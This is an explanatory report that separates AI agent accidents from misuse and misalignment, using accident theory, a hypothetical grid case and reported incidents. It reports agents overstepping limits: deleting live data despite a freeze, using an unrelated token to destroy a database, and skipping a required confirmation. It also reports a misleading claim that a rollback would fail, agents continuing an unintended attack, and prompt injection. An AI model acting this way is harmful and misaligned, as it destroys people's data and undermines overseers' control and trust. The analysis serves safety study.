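# AI agent accidents that are neither misuse nor misalignment

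## What counts as an AI agent accident

An AI agent accident is harm that nobody intended and that an AI agent causes through error or incompetence while pursuing the task people gave it. For example, an agent might mistakenly delete the only copy of a database during a clean-up job. Misuse, by contrast, is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. Misalignment is harm from a system that pursues something it knows or represents as unintended by its developer or user.

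An AI agent is a system that runs on an AI model and takes actions through tools, such as issuing commands, calling programming interfaces or making payments. A chatbot that only writes text leaves any action to its reader. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's failures can do more damage because humans have fewer chances to step in between the error and the harm.

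The developer trains the model, and the deployer runs the agent and decides what it may access. One company can be both, but often a developer does not know about the database or power network that a deployer has connected to its model. Many agents run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which laws usually define by the amount of computing used to train them.

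An agent's permissions are the actions and data that the surrounding system technically allows it, whatever its instructions say. A model may fail to follow the instruction "Do not delete anything", but it cannot delete records through a database account that lacks the right to delete. Bengio and colleagues list permissions alongside two other features of a deployment: access, meaning the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, and criticality, the importance of the systems it deals with. They discuss these features in relation to loss of control, but all three matter just as much for how far an ordinary error can spread.

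In a hypothetical case, an electric utility has an agent manage its switching orders, which tell operators which switches on the network to open or close, and when. At 15:00, a supervisor tells the agent to cancel the expired orders. The list gives expiry times in local time, which is four hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), but the agent reads them as UTC. It therefore treats an order valid until 18:00 as having expired at 14:00 local time and cancels it, along with several dozen other valid orders. The load transfers scheduled in those orders never happen, so lines overload and a region loses power. Nobody dies, but property losses reach 2 billion dollars. The size of the loss matters because statutes such as California's define catastrophic risk by the kind and amount of harm.

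### How earlier classifications place accidents

By 2019 the usual practice was to divide AI risks into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described accident risks as harms from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways", with a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings as the typical example. That definition is broad enough to include a system that works against its makers. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, used the term similarly in writing for policymakers, and listed power plants and financial markets among the places where fragile machine learning could fail.

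Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought structure was missing, meaning the incentives and competitive environment around a technology. They separated the perspectives by asking what would have to change to prevent the harm. Preventing misuse would require changing a malicious person's motives or access, and preventing an accident would require changing an engineer's competence or caution. If the cause is structural, changing any one person's behavior would leave the risk about the same.

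An accident can have both technical and organizational causes. After a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

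More recent classifications split the wide accident category in two. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and name four areas of risk, each with a key driver:

- Misuse: the user has the system cause harm against the developer's intent. The driver is that the user is an adversary.
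- Misalignment: the system takes actions that it knows the developer did not intend. The driver is that the AI is an adversary.
- Mistakes: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that it would. The driver is that the real world is complex.
- Structural risks: harm comes out of the dynamics among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The drivers are incentives, culture and the like.

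In the paper's example of a mistake, which is similar to the switching orders, an agent that runs a power grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. The paper describes its four areas as "not a categorization" because they overlap and leave things out. It groups them this way because different areas call for different safeguards.

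Whether a harm counts as misalignment depends on what the system "knows", a word Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They call a system's behaviour misaligned if it causes harm for *intrinsic* reasons that the designers would not endorse, meaning factors in the system or its training, including ones the system could not put into words. *Extrinsic* reasons lie in the system's surroundings. An assistant that jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral has made a mistake. A model that rejects loan applicants because of a bias it learned in training is misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles a plan.

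If the list of orders never stated its time zone, the reason was extrinsic and the blackout was a mistake. If the list did state it, and researchers could have recovered that fact from the model's internal activations, a strict reader of the definition might call the blackout misalignment. That conflicts with the paper's remark that mistakes come from a lack of capabilities or information, since a misread time zone seems to result from such a lack. The narrower definition at the start of this section avoids the problem because it counts as misalignment only cases where the system represented that someone would object.

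Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the model, so examining the model is enough to assess it for given inputs. They say that assessing mistakes also requires looking at the deployment. A developer who tested the utility's model in isolation would learn little about what happens when it receives a list in local time and has permission to cancel live orders.

The paper then leaves mistakes out of its remaining sections, arguing that defences strong enough to stop an adversary should also stop an error, and that ordinary safety engineering already copes with human mistakes in industry. It considers severe harm more likely from research agents that develop a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and from military uses, where competition pushes people to deploy despite the risk. For the remaining risk, it suggests more capable systems, keeping AI out of settings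 with extreme stakes, "shields" that check each action before it takes effect, and deployment in stages. The argument may well be right, but it rests on analogy and holds only if people go on applying those precautions to AI. It also covers only harm large enough to "significantly harm humanity", so it leaves open how likely much smaller accidents are, such as a regional blackout.

Bengio and colleagues divide the field differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They split malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control. Reliability challenges include fabricated information, failures of basic reasoning, failures on unfamiliar inputs and errors in using tools. Loss of control covers hypothesised scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The switching-order case belongs under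 reliability, which they define as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intended. For agents, a narrower definition is more useful, in which reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent does what it should, as distinct from how often it succeeds on average. If two agents both handle 99 orders in 100 correctly, the one whose failures are unpredictable is harder to guard against.

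Labels in this literature are an unreliable guide to which cases are accidents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses "tool misuse" for cases where the agent has a benign goal but makes an error in turning it into a concrete action, such as making a transfer to the wrong account, deleting files as a side effect, or taking an irreversible step without confirmation. These cases are accidents as this report uses the term, since no person misuses anything.

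### Three questions

Three questions are enough to sort most cases without relying on labels. In the last question, "the principal" means the person or organisation the agent acts for.

1. Did a person intend the harm?
2. Did the agent pursue the task it had been given?
3. Did the agent represent that its principal would object?

An AI agent accident is harm that an agent causes while working on its task, when nobody intended the harm and nothing in the agent represented that its principal would object. If a person intended the harm and used the agent to cause it, it is misuse. If nobody intended the harm but the agent represented that its principal would object and went ahead anyway, it is misalignment.

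An agent represents an objection when its written reasoning, or some internal state that researchers can detect, carries the information that the principal would not want the action. "Represent" here implies nothing about consciousness. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes a system that is supposed to make money on the stock market but fails because it was mistaken about a price from a system that tries, perhaps successfully, to do something its designers do not want.

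Anyone who applies the questions has to use the task and the principal's wishes as they stood before the harm. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, observes that people can reconstruct intentions so freely afterwards that almost any bad result can be called "unintended", which makes misalignment a catch-all explanation for failure. He also notes that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and that a misaligned one may cause none.

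The switching-order case is an accident because nobody wanted a blackout and the agent was doing its job of cancelling expired orders. By its calculation of the times, the orders had expired, so nothing in its reasoning suggested that the supervisor would object. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, is not an accident in this sense, because OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was unintended and continued. Großmann reports that the evaluation organisation METR called it a "misalignment incident".

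Small changes to the invented case move it elsewhere.

| What happens | Person intended harm? | Task pursued? | Objection represented? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the time zone | No | Yes | No | Accident |
| A dismissed engineer plants false expiry times to cause a blackout | Yes | Yes | No | Misuse |
| The agent notes that a dispatcher must confirm each cancellation, and cancels without asking | No | Yes | Yes | Misalignment, with an accident mixed in if the times are also wrong |
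| The agent takes "expired" to mean "more than a day old" | No | Doubtful | No | Usually an accident |

Prompt injection resembles the case of the dismissed engineer. An attacker hides instructions in a website or database that the agent will read. The agent's user and developer may both be blameless, but the attacker intended the harm.

### Where the boundary blurs

The hardest cases are those where an agent breaks an explicit instruction to finish its task. Suppose the utility's standing instructions require a dispatcher to confirm every cancellation, and the agent skips this step. The agent has still pursued its task, but whether it represented that someone would object depends on what happened during the run. The instruction may have dropped out of the text the model was processing, or the model may have interpreted it as applying only to urgent orders. The model may also have stated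 the rule in its reasoning, noted that the dispatcher is slow to answer, and gone ahead without confirmation.

Researchers who label agent failures face the same problem. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures from the record of an agent's steps, has one label for an agent that has the correct goal but ignores directives and skips steps "despite having enough information". Its label for an agent that violates a key constraint because it misunderstood is "Intent–Plan Misalignment". Under the definitions used here, a misunderstanding suggests an accident rather than misalignment. Skipping a step despite having enough information could be either, because a rule can be present in the model's input without influencing what it does next.

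*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a test of whether agents know when to ask for help, comes closer to the question about objections. Its "Alignment" heading covers both agents that redefine the goal without recognising the deviation and agents that submit output despite explicit evidence that it is wrong. Only the first kind counts as an accident here. The time zone error would go under a separate heading, "Logic", which covers wrong beliefs in a chain of reasoning.

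Even a complete log may not place an accident in a single category. If the agent noted the confirmation rule, overrode it, and had also misread the time zone, then the override removed the check, the misreading caused the damage, and the blackout required both. Shah and colleagues expect such mixtures and advise using the safeguards for each component, which seems sensible. Anyone who counts accidents must still decide how to count mixed cases, a question that also arises with the data an agent deleted at the company PocketOS. The answer matters less to the deployer. If the utility's software had refused any cancellation without a dispatcher's sign-off, the live orders would have had that check however the agent's behavior is classified.

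It is also hard to classify cases where an agent does something other than its task and shows no sign of representing an objection, as with the agent that takes "expired" to mean "more than a day old". A one-off misreading is an accident by any ordinary standard. But training can also give a model a stable goal that differs from the intended one, which Shah and colleagues count as misalignment whether or not the model ever represents the difference. A single run is not enough to distinguish the two. Repeated runs help somewhat, and researchers can measure how much of a model's error is inconsistency and how much is a steady tendency toward the same wrong result.

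An accident can also occur without any error by the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" for any unintended harm, which includes harm from poor execution and from faithful execution of a task whose description left something out. For example, the agent might read every time correctly and cancel an order that has expired, while a repair crew that is running late still depends on it. Under the three questions, this is an accident, but whoever wrote the task made the error.

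### Whether the word excuses anyone

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argued that calling harm an "accident" absolves those who research, develop or deploy the technology, when "they should have known better". He wrote that the word makes the harm sound unpredictable, when people could see the risk and did not take it seriously. He also objected to "misuse", because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. Without regulation, he expects reckless deployment by default, by people who do not bear the full consequences. He was writing about existential risk ("x-risk"), but his argument also applies to a utility that lets an agent cancel live orders with no check. He later clarified that he mainly objected to treating the two words as if they covered every case.

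Most of the replies to his post disputed what "accident" implies. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, pointed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while still blaming Boeing. Steven Byrnes mentioned that the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame in its report. Erich Grunewald added that in aviation the word means something like an unplanned and undesired loss. In this sense, "accident" describes how a harm comes about, not who is to blame. The three questions also leave out what the deployer ought to have foreseen, so the blackout would still be an accident even if the utility were grossly negligent.

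The replies do not fully answer the objection. Olivier Coutu noted that people in road safety are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault, and Byrnes allowed that some readers may hear it that way. Krueger called Shah's reply a good point, but still worried that framing the matter around blame would lead people to conclude that developers need only be more careful, and to overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution. The Uber crash supports him on this point, since the engineers had a working emergency brake and turned it off.

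## Theories of why systems with sound goals have serious accidents

Sociologists, psychologists and engineers were studying unintended accidents long before anyone built an AI agent. Disasters happened at nuclear plants, at chemical works and on aircraft even though the people running them wanted to avoid disasters and had safeguards. The researchers' theories differ on whether anyone could have prevented those accidents, but most hold that investigators should look beyond the last person who made a mistake.

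### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which over half of a reactor's core melted. *Accidents, Normal* attributes the accident to four failures, three of which had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

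In Perrow's theory, a system is prone to such accidents when it has two properties:

- Interactive complexity: parts of the system can affect one another in ways that its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot quickly understand. Feedback loops, shared components and indirect information all add to it.
- Tight coupling: trouble in one part spreads quickly to others because there is little slack. Steps cannot wait, they have to happen in a fixed order, and substitutes are scarce.

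A dam is tightly coupled but not very complex, so people can understand why it fails even if they cannot stop the failure. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can fill in for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine to defeat the safeguards and then spread before anyone understands them. Perrow calls this a system accident. He considers it "normal" because it is inescapable in such a system, even if it is rare.

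Live permissions, which let an agent act on the real system instead of a test copy, can make a system's interactions harder to foresee and its parts more tightly coupled. The agent chooses its own sequence of steps, and a single account may let it reach systems that engineers had kept apart. Its commands take effect within seconds, and other software may act on the results before anyone reads the log. Automated trading was tightly coupled well before AI agents existed, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour. A deployer can loosen the coupling without changing the model, for example by holding every cancellation for an hour before it takes effect.

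Perrow would call the misread time zone in the switching-order case a component failure. One part went wrong, and the system was coupled tightly enough for the effects to spread. A system accident would need a second fault. Suppose the utility's display software also treats a cancelled order as a finished job. That fault is harmless as long as people cancel only expired orders, and without it a dispatcher would normally notice a missing load transfer. When it combines with the misread time zone, the screen shows a normal network while the lines overload.

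Perrow considers component-failure accidents preventable and far more common than system accidents. He says that Chernobyl, Bhopal, the Challenger disaster and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were all avoidable because they resulted from large mistakes by designers, managers and workers. In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents and that its concepts are too poorly defined to make clear which ones. If an agent deletes the wrong database because someone gave it too much access, that is probably a component failure, and Perrow's theory gives no reason to think it was inevitable.

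Some researchers argue that AI makes system accidents more likely. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a 2018 argument by Maas, who pointed to the opacity of AI systems, the speed at which they interact, their designers' competing objectives and the race between competitors. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) adds that operators understand a system less well as its AI components become more complex and take on broader roles. Both arguments are based on the design of the systems and the incentives around them, not on counts of accidents.

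### Several weak defences

The psychologist James Reason's account covers more cases because it does not require an interaction that baffles the operators. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident can happen when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

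Reason distinguished two sources of holes. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, such as slips and broken procedures. Latent conditions are weaknesses created earlier by designers, managers and others that can lie dormant for years. In the switching-order case, the agent's misreading takes the place of the active failure. The latent conditions might include a list that does not state its time zone, an account with the right to cancel live orders, and a confirmation rule that exists only as an instruction. If the utility had removed the account's right to cancel live orders, the same misreading would have produced an error message.

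Nuclear power provides some evidence that latent conditions are important. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) cites an industry analysis that found 387 root causes for 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984. Human performance problems made up 52% of these causes and design deficiencies 33%, but Reason estimated that only about 8% of all the root causes began with the operators. The exact shares depend on how the analysts defined their categories. Reason concluded that safety specialists should look for latent conditions, which they can find in advance, because they can rarely predict the particular slip that will set off an accident.

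Reason also noted that operators often disable defences for reasons that seem sensible at the time. At Chernobyl, the test plan required operators to switch off the emergency core cooling system. An agent could similarly remove a file lock that was blocking its task without working out why the lock was there.

### Accidents in which every part works

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) argues that safety engineers have concentrated too much on failures. Unlike a valve, software does not wear out, and it usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe.

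At a chemical plant in England, programmers had set the control computer to sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if a fault appeared. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, when it received a signal indicating low oil in a gearbox. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the cooling water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere, although every component had worked as specified.

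Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process model, which is its representation of the system's current state. Feedback keeps that model up to date. Keeping the system safe means enforcing constraints on its behavior, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when interactions between the system's parts violate those constraints.

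The switching agent had the wrong time in its process model and received no feedback that would have corrected it. The system lacked a constraint that nobody may cancel an order while work still depends on it. This constraint would also have protected the repair crew that was running late in the earlier variant of the case, whereas making the agent more accurate would not have.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the same approach to AI and argues that people in the field routinely confuse making a system safer with making it work better. However, Leveson writes that scientific evaluations of her method's new tools, and comparisons with the traditional ones, are only beginning.

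### Why the supervisor may be unable to help

An obvious safeguard is a person who watches the agent and steps in when something goes wrong. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why that person is often badly placed to do so. It describes process plants and flight decks, where automation did the routine work and left operators the tasks that designers could not automate.

An operator who only monitors loses the skill needed to take over and lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. Vigilance studies had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators also stop monitoring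 automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

More practice would not solve all of this. Designers install automatic control because it can decide faster than a person and take more into account, so no person can check each decision as it happens. The utility's dispatcher would have to recalculate every expiry time to catch the agent's error, which is the work the utility wanted to hand over. Making the dispatcher click "approve" might not help much either. Bainbridge observed that plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by having them write a log, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists "approval fatigue" among the problems of agents that work with a human in the loop.

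Bainbridge's analysis carries over to AI agents by analogy, except that many agents can stop and wait with little disruption, whereas an aircraft in flight cannot. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and cheap, and an agent tidying a file store could pause whenever it meets something unexpected. But an agent halfway through a sequence of switching operations might leave the network in a dangerous state if it stopped. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that if engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the process.

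### Organisations that had few accidents

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others studied what they called high-reliability organisations, which did dangerous and complicated work with few accidents. According to Reason, the cases included US Navy nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. People there expected errors and trained to recover from them. They rehearsed familiar failures, tried to imagine new ones, and treated a single failure as a possible sign of a wider problem.

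This research also offers an answer to a dilemma Perrow raised. He argued that tight coupling requires central control, because events move too fast for consultation, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the problem, and he doubted that an organisation could have both. The high-reliability researchers found organisations that ran on a normal hierarchy in routine work, let the experts on the spot take control in an emergency, and then returned to the hierarchy. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) concludes that in high-risk uses an AI system and the people around it must together function as a high-reliability organisation.

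Perrow's reply relies largely on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and the interests of groups within the organisations hindered learning from mistakes. Sagan also argued that redundancy, meaning backup parts and extra safety devices, can do more harm than good. For example, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

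Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both theories. They argue that the supposedly high-reliability systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can delay its landings. They also object that almost any organisation still operating would meet Roberts's criterion, which is that it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They fault Perrow for considering redundancy the only engineering remedy, since engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or install an interlock that blocks an unsafe action.

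The point about loose coupling is persuasive for air traffic control, but it could become circular. If a good safety record is always taken as evidence that a system was loosely coupled, no record can count against Perrow. The point also does not address the nuclear plants on Reason's list, which Perrow himself regards as complex and tightly coupled. Both views lead to some of the same advice for deployers, such as leaving enough time between an agent's decision and its effect for someone to notice a mistake.

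### The arithmetic of long tasks

Syed and colleagues note that agents act over many steps and that their errors compound. In the simplest model, an agent completes each step correctly with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps without error is then *pⁿ*.

| Success per step (*p*) | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
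| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets an agent handle tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. At *p* = 0.99 the chance falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 0.999 after 693.

Real steps are not independent. Agents notice and repair some of their errors, so the simple model is too pessimistic. If an agent makes an error in one step out of 100 but fixes nine out of ten errors before they matter, its effective *p* is 0.999, and it completes 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. An agent can repair an error only if it gets feedback that reveals the error and can still undo the action, which is impossible if it has deleted the only copy of a database.

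Agents also build on their errors, so the same average error rate per step can correspond to very different patterns of damage. Suppose an agent makes one error per 100 steps on average. If the errors are independent, about 63% of its 100-step runs contain at least one. If they come in bursts of 20, because the agent keeps relying on one wrong belief, only 5% of the runs contain any error, but each of those contains 20. The switching agent, for example, cancelled several dozen orders because of a single misreading.

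A failed task is usually not an accident, because most errors lead to a wrong answer or a program that does not run. How often an agent makes a destructive error that gets past the defences is a more useful measure of accident risk than how often it fails a task.

### Large fleets and shared faults

Even a very low rate of destructive errors causes many accidents when many agents are at work. If 10,000 agents each do 50 tasks a day, they complete 500,000 tasks a day. At one destructive error per million tasks, they will make one every two days on average, or about 180 a year. If the errors are independent, they will mostly affect different companies on different days. Each affected company may suffer badly, but the others can carry on and perhaps help it recover.

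Suppose ten neighbouring utilities each use a switching agent, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious error on any given day. The region will average one serious error every 100 days. If the errors are independent, two or more utilities will fail on the same day only about once in 60 years, so a utility in trouble can usually draw on its neighbours. Common-mode failure changes that, because one fault makes many supposedly separate systems fail in the same way.

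Suppose instead that all ten agents run the same model and that every error comes from something they share, such as an update that changes how the model reads times. The average is still one error per 100 days, but the errors arrive together, so all ten utilities fail at once every 1,000 days. None has a working neighbour to draw on, and ten outages that the region could have handled separately become one large blackout. Real fleets would fall somewhere in between, because agents on the same model still differ in their instructions, data and permissions.

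Shared faults also weaken checks. Leveson warns that common-mode failures can defeat redundancy, and a second agent that reviews the first is a form of redundancy. If the first agent makes a serious error in 1 case in 1,000, and the reviewer independently misses 1 error in 1,000, a bad action gets through once in a million cases. If the reviewer misses one in ten of the first agent's errors because it shares their cause, a bad action gets through about once in 10,000 cases, or 100 times as often. Using a different model for the review helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

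Some evidence suggests that such faults may not cascade. Before 2000, engineers worried that computers everywhere would misread the new date, a common-mode failure on a global scale. Perrow credits widespread repair work with preventing a disaster, but he also notes that the many failures that did occur stayed isolated, which he took as a sign that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. This is reassuring, but everyone knew the date of the fault years in advance, whereas a deployer may get no warning of a fault in a new model.

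### Better models and wider permissions

One view is that better models will end these accidents. Shah and colleagues list more capable systems among their remedies for mistakes, and a more capable agent may well misread fewer lists, catch more of its own errors and ask before it does something irreversible. Civil aviation gives this view some support. Perrow acknowledges that its accident rate has fallen, and that the parts of a jet engine interact more simply than those of the piston engine it replaced.

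The opposing claim is that people will grant agents wider permissions as errors become rarer. Expected losses depend on the number of tasks, the chance of a destructive error per task and the average cost of an error. Suppose the fleet of 10,000 agents has one destructive error every two days and each costs $10,000, for an expected loss of $5,000 a day. A new model makes a tenth as many errors per task, and deployers respond by giving their agents four times as many tasks and access to systems where an error costs $100,000. Accidents now happen once every five days, but the expected loss has risen to $20,000 a day.

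There are reasons to expect people to behave this way. Bainbridge described operators who stopped watching equipment that had worked well. Reason observed that spending on production brings quick and fairly certain rewards, while the feedback from spending on safety is mostly negative and intermittent, so managers tend to favour production when the two conflict. Perrow described how US power companies took a small, fairly safe reactor design from the nuclear navy and scaled it up to an unsafe size to save money. But none of them studied AI agents, and their work does not indicate how much of the gain from better models would be lost to wider permissions.

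Better models will probably have fewer accidents per task. Total losses could still rise, but that depends on what deployers choose to do. For example, a company could require human approval before an agent deletes the company's last backup, however good the agent's record becomes.

### The missing accident rate

None of these theories gives an accident rate for agents. Perrow says system accidents are inevitable in some systems but rare, without saying how rare. Reason admitted in 1990 that his picture of latent failures was "far from being a workable theory". Leveson deliberately defines risk by the strength of controls rather than the probability of failure.

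The calculations do not establish an accident rate either, because they assume one destructive error per million tasks. The same fleet would have five accidents a day at one error per 100,000 tasks, and one every five and a half years at one per billion. Testing could narrow the range, but ruling out such rare errors takes an enormous number of trials.

Even a reliable count of small accidents would not give the rate of catastrophes. After the Bhopal disaster, which killed thousands of people, the US government calculated that 17 chemical releases in the United States in 20 years had the same catastrophic potential. None became a second Bhopal, because the other conditions were absent. Perrow mentions the wind direction, the number of people nearby and whether they had any warning. Similarly, the number of databases that agents delete would be little help in estimating the chance of a regional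 blackout unless one also knew how often agents had permission to operate the power grid and what could stop their commands from reaching the switches.

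## AI agents that deleted data and interrupted services

Between July 2025 and autumn 2026, journalists reported cases in which an AI agent deleted data or took down a service during ordinary office or programming work. Five of these cases were reported in enough detail to trace at least part of the sequence from the task to the deletion or outage.

Reports like these can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how common it is, because they don't count the tasks that agents finished without trouble. They are also an unrepresentative sample. A company that quietly restores its data has little reason to tell anyone, and one of the five cases became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. Dramatic stories, however, spread widely. One founder's post about his deleted database had over 6.8 million views within five days, and many of the articles about it simply repeat his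 account.

All five cases involve files, databases or cloud services. None involves an agent that traded in a financial market or controlled physical equipment. Agents may have had fewer permissions in those settings, or operators may not have disclosed their accidents. These cases are not enough to determine which.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. Fortune reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. According to Lemkin's posts, the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database despite the freeze.

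The only explanation of what triggered the deletion came from the agent, which wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database, and said this "should never be possible". The freeze was apparently only an instruction not to act and did not restrict the agent's access.

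The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He recovered the data himself, but the loss could have become permanent if he had believed the agent.

Nobody intended the deletion, and the agent seems to have been working on Lemkin's project when it happened. It is less clear whether the agent predicted that he would object. He had forbidden changes, but without a record of what the agent wrote before the deletion, the case could be either an accident or misalignment.

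### Amazon: two descriptions of one outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, let an agent called Kiro make changes to a system that customers use. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*). The service interruption lasted 13 hours.

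Rebuilding an environment from scratch is a common repair that does no harm on a test system, but it stops a live service until the rebuild is finished. Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its agents as extensions of the engineers who ran them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers had not required it. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

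The damage was small. In its public reply, Amazon said the event had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. GeekWire reported that the region was in mainland China. The Financial Times noted that an AWS outage in October 2025, which took ChatGPT and many other services offline for 15 hours, was far more severe.

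Amazon disputed the cause. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of rights attached to an account), and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates this reply to around 20 February.

This is compatible with the newspaper's account, because the outage required both the broad role, which allowed the deletion, and the agent's choice to delete the environment instead of making a different repair. Amazon has a point that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show whether an agent is more likely than an engineer to delete a live environment. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, though the article gives no figures to check this against. Both accounts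 are imperfect evidence, because Amazon sells Kiro to customers and the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

Amazon also disputed the report of a second outage. Three employees had told the Financial Times that an earlier disruption involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon called the claim of a second event at AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The company therefore seems to dispute which division had the outage, not whether it happened. The Standard later placed both outages in December, although the Financial Times had dated only one of them to that month.

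In March 2026 Amazon published another correction, this time about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one outage involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed wrong advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. That is not an agent accident in the sense used here, because a person acted on the advice.

The December outage fits the definition better than the Replit case does. Nobody wanted the interruption, and the agent was making the kind of change the engineers had asked for. Neither side says that the agent broke a rule against deletion or showed any sign of expecting an objection. On the available evidence, the outage counts as an accident, regardless of which event is considered its cause.

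### PocketOS: nine seconds and a forgotten token

PocketOS sells software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion of its database is the best documented of the five cases, because the customer and the cloud provider both published accounts. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described this sequence:

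1. A coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is a test version of the system. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not fit.
3. It set about fixing this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
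4. In a file unrelated to the task, it found a token, a string of characters that authorises commands to Railway's programming interface (API). Crane's company had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also carried the right to delete volumes.
5. Railway's API executed the command at once, without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database and its backups. Crane says that all of them were gone in nine seconds.

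The next morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. By the time he wrote his post, PocketOS was running again on a three-month-old backup.

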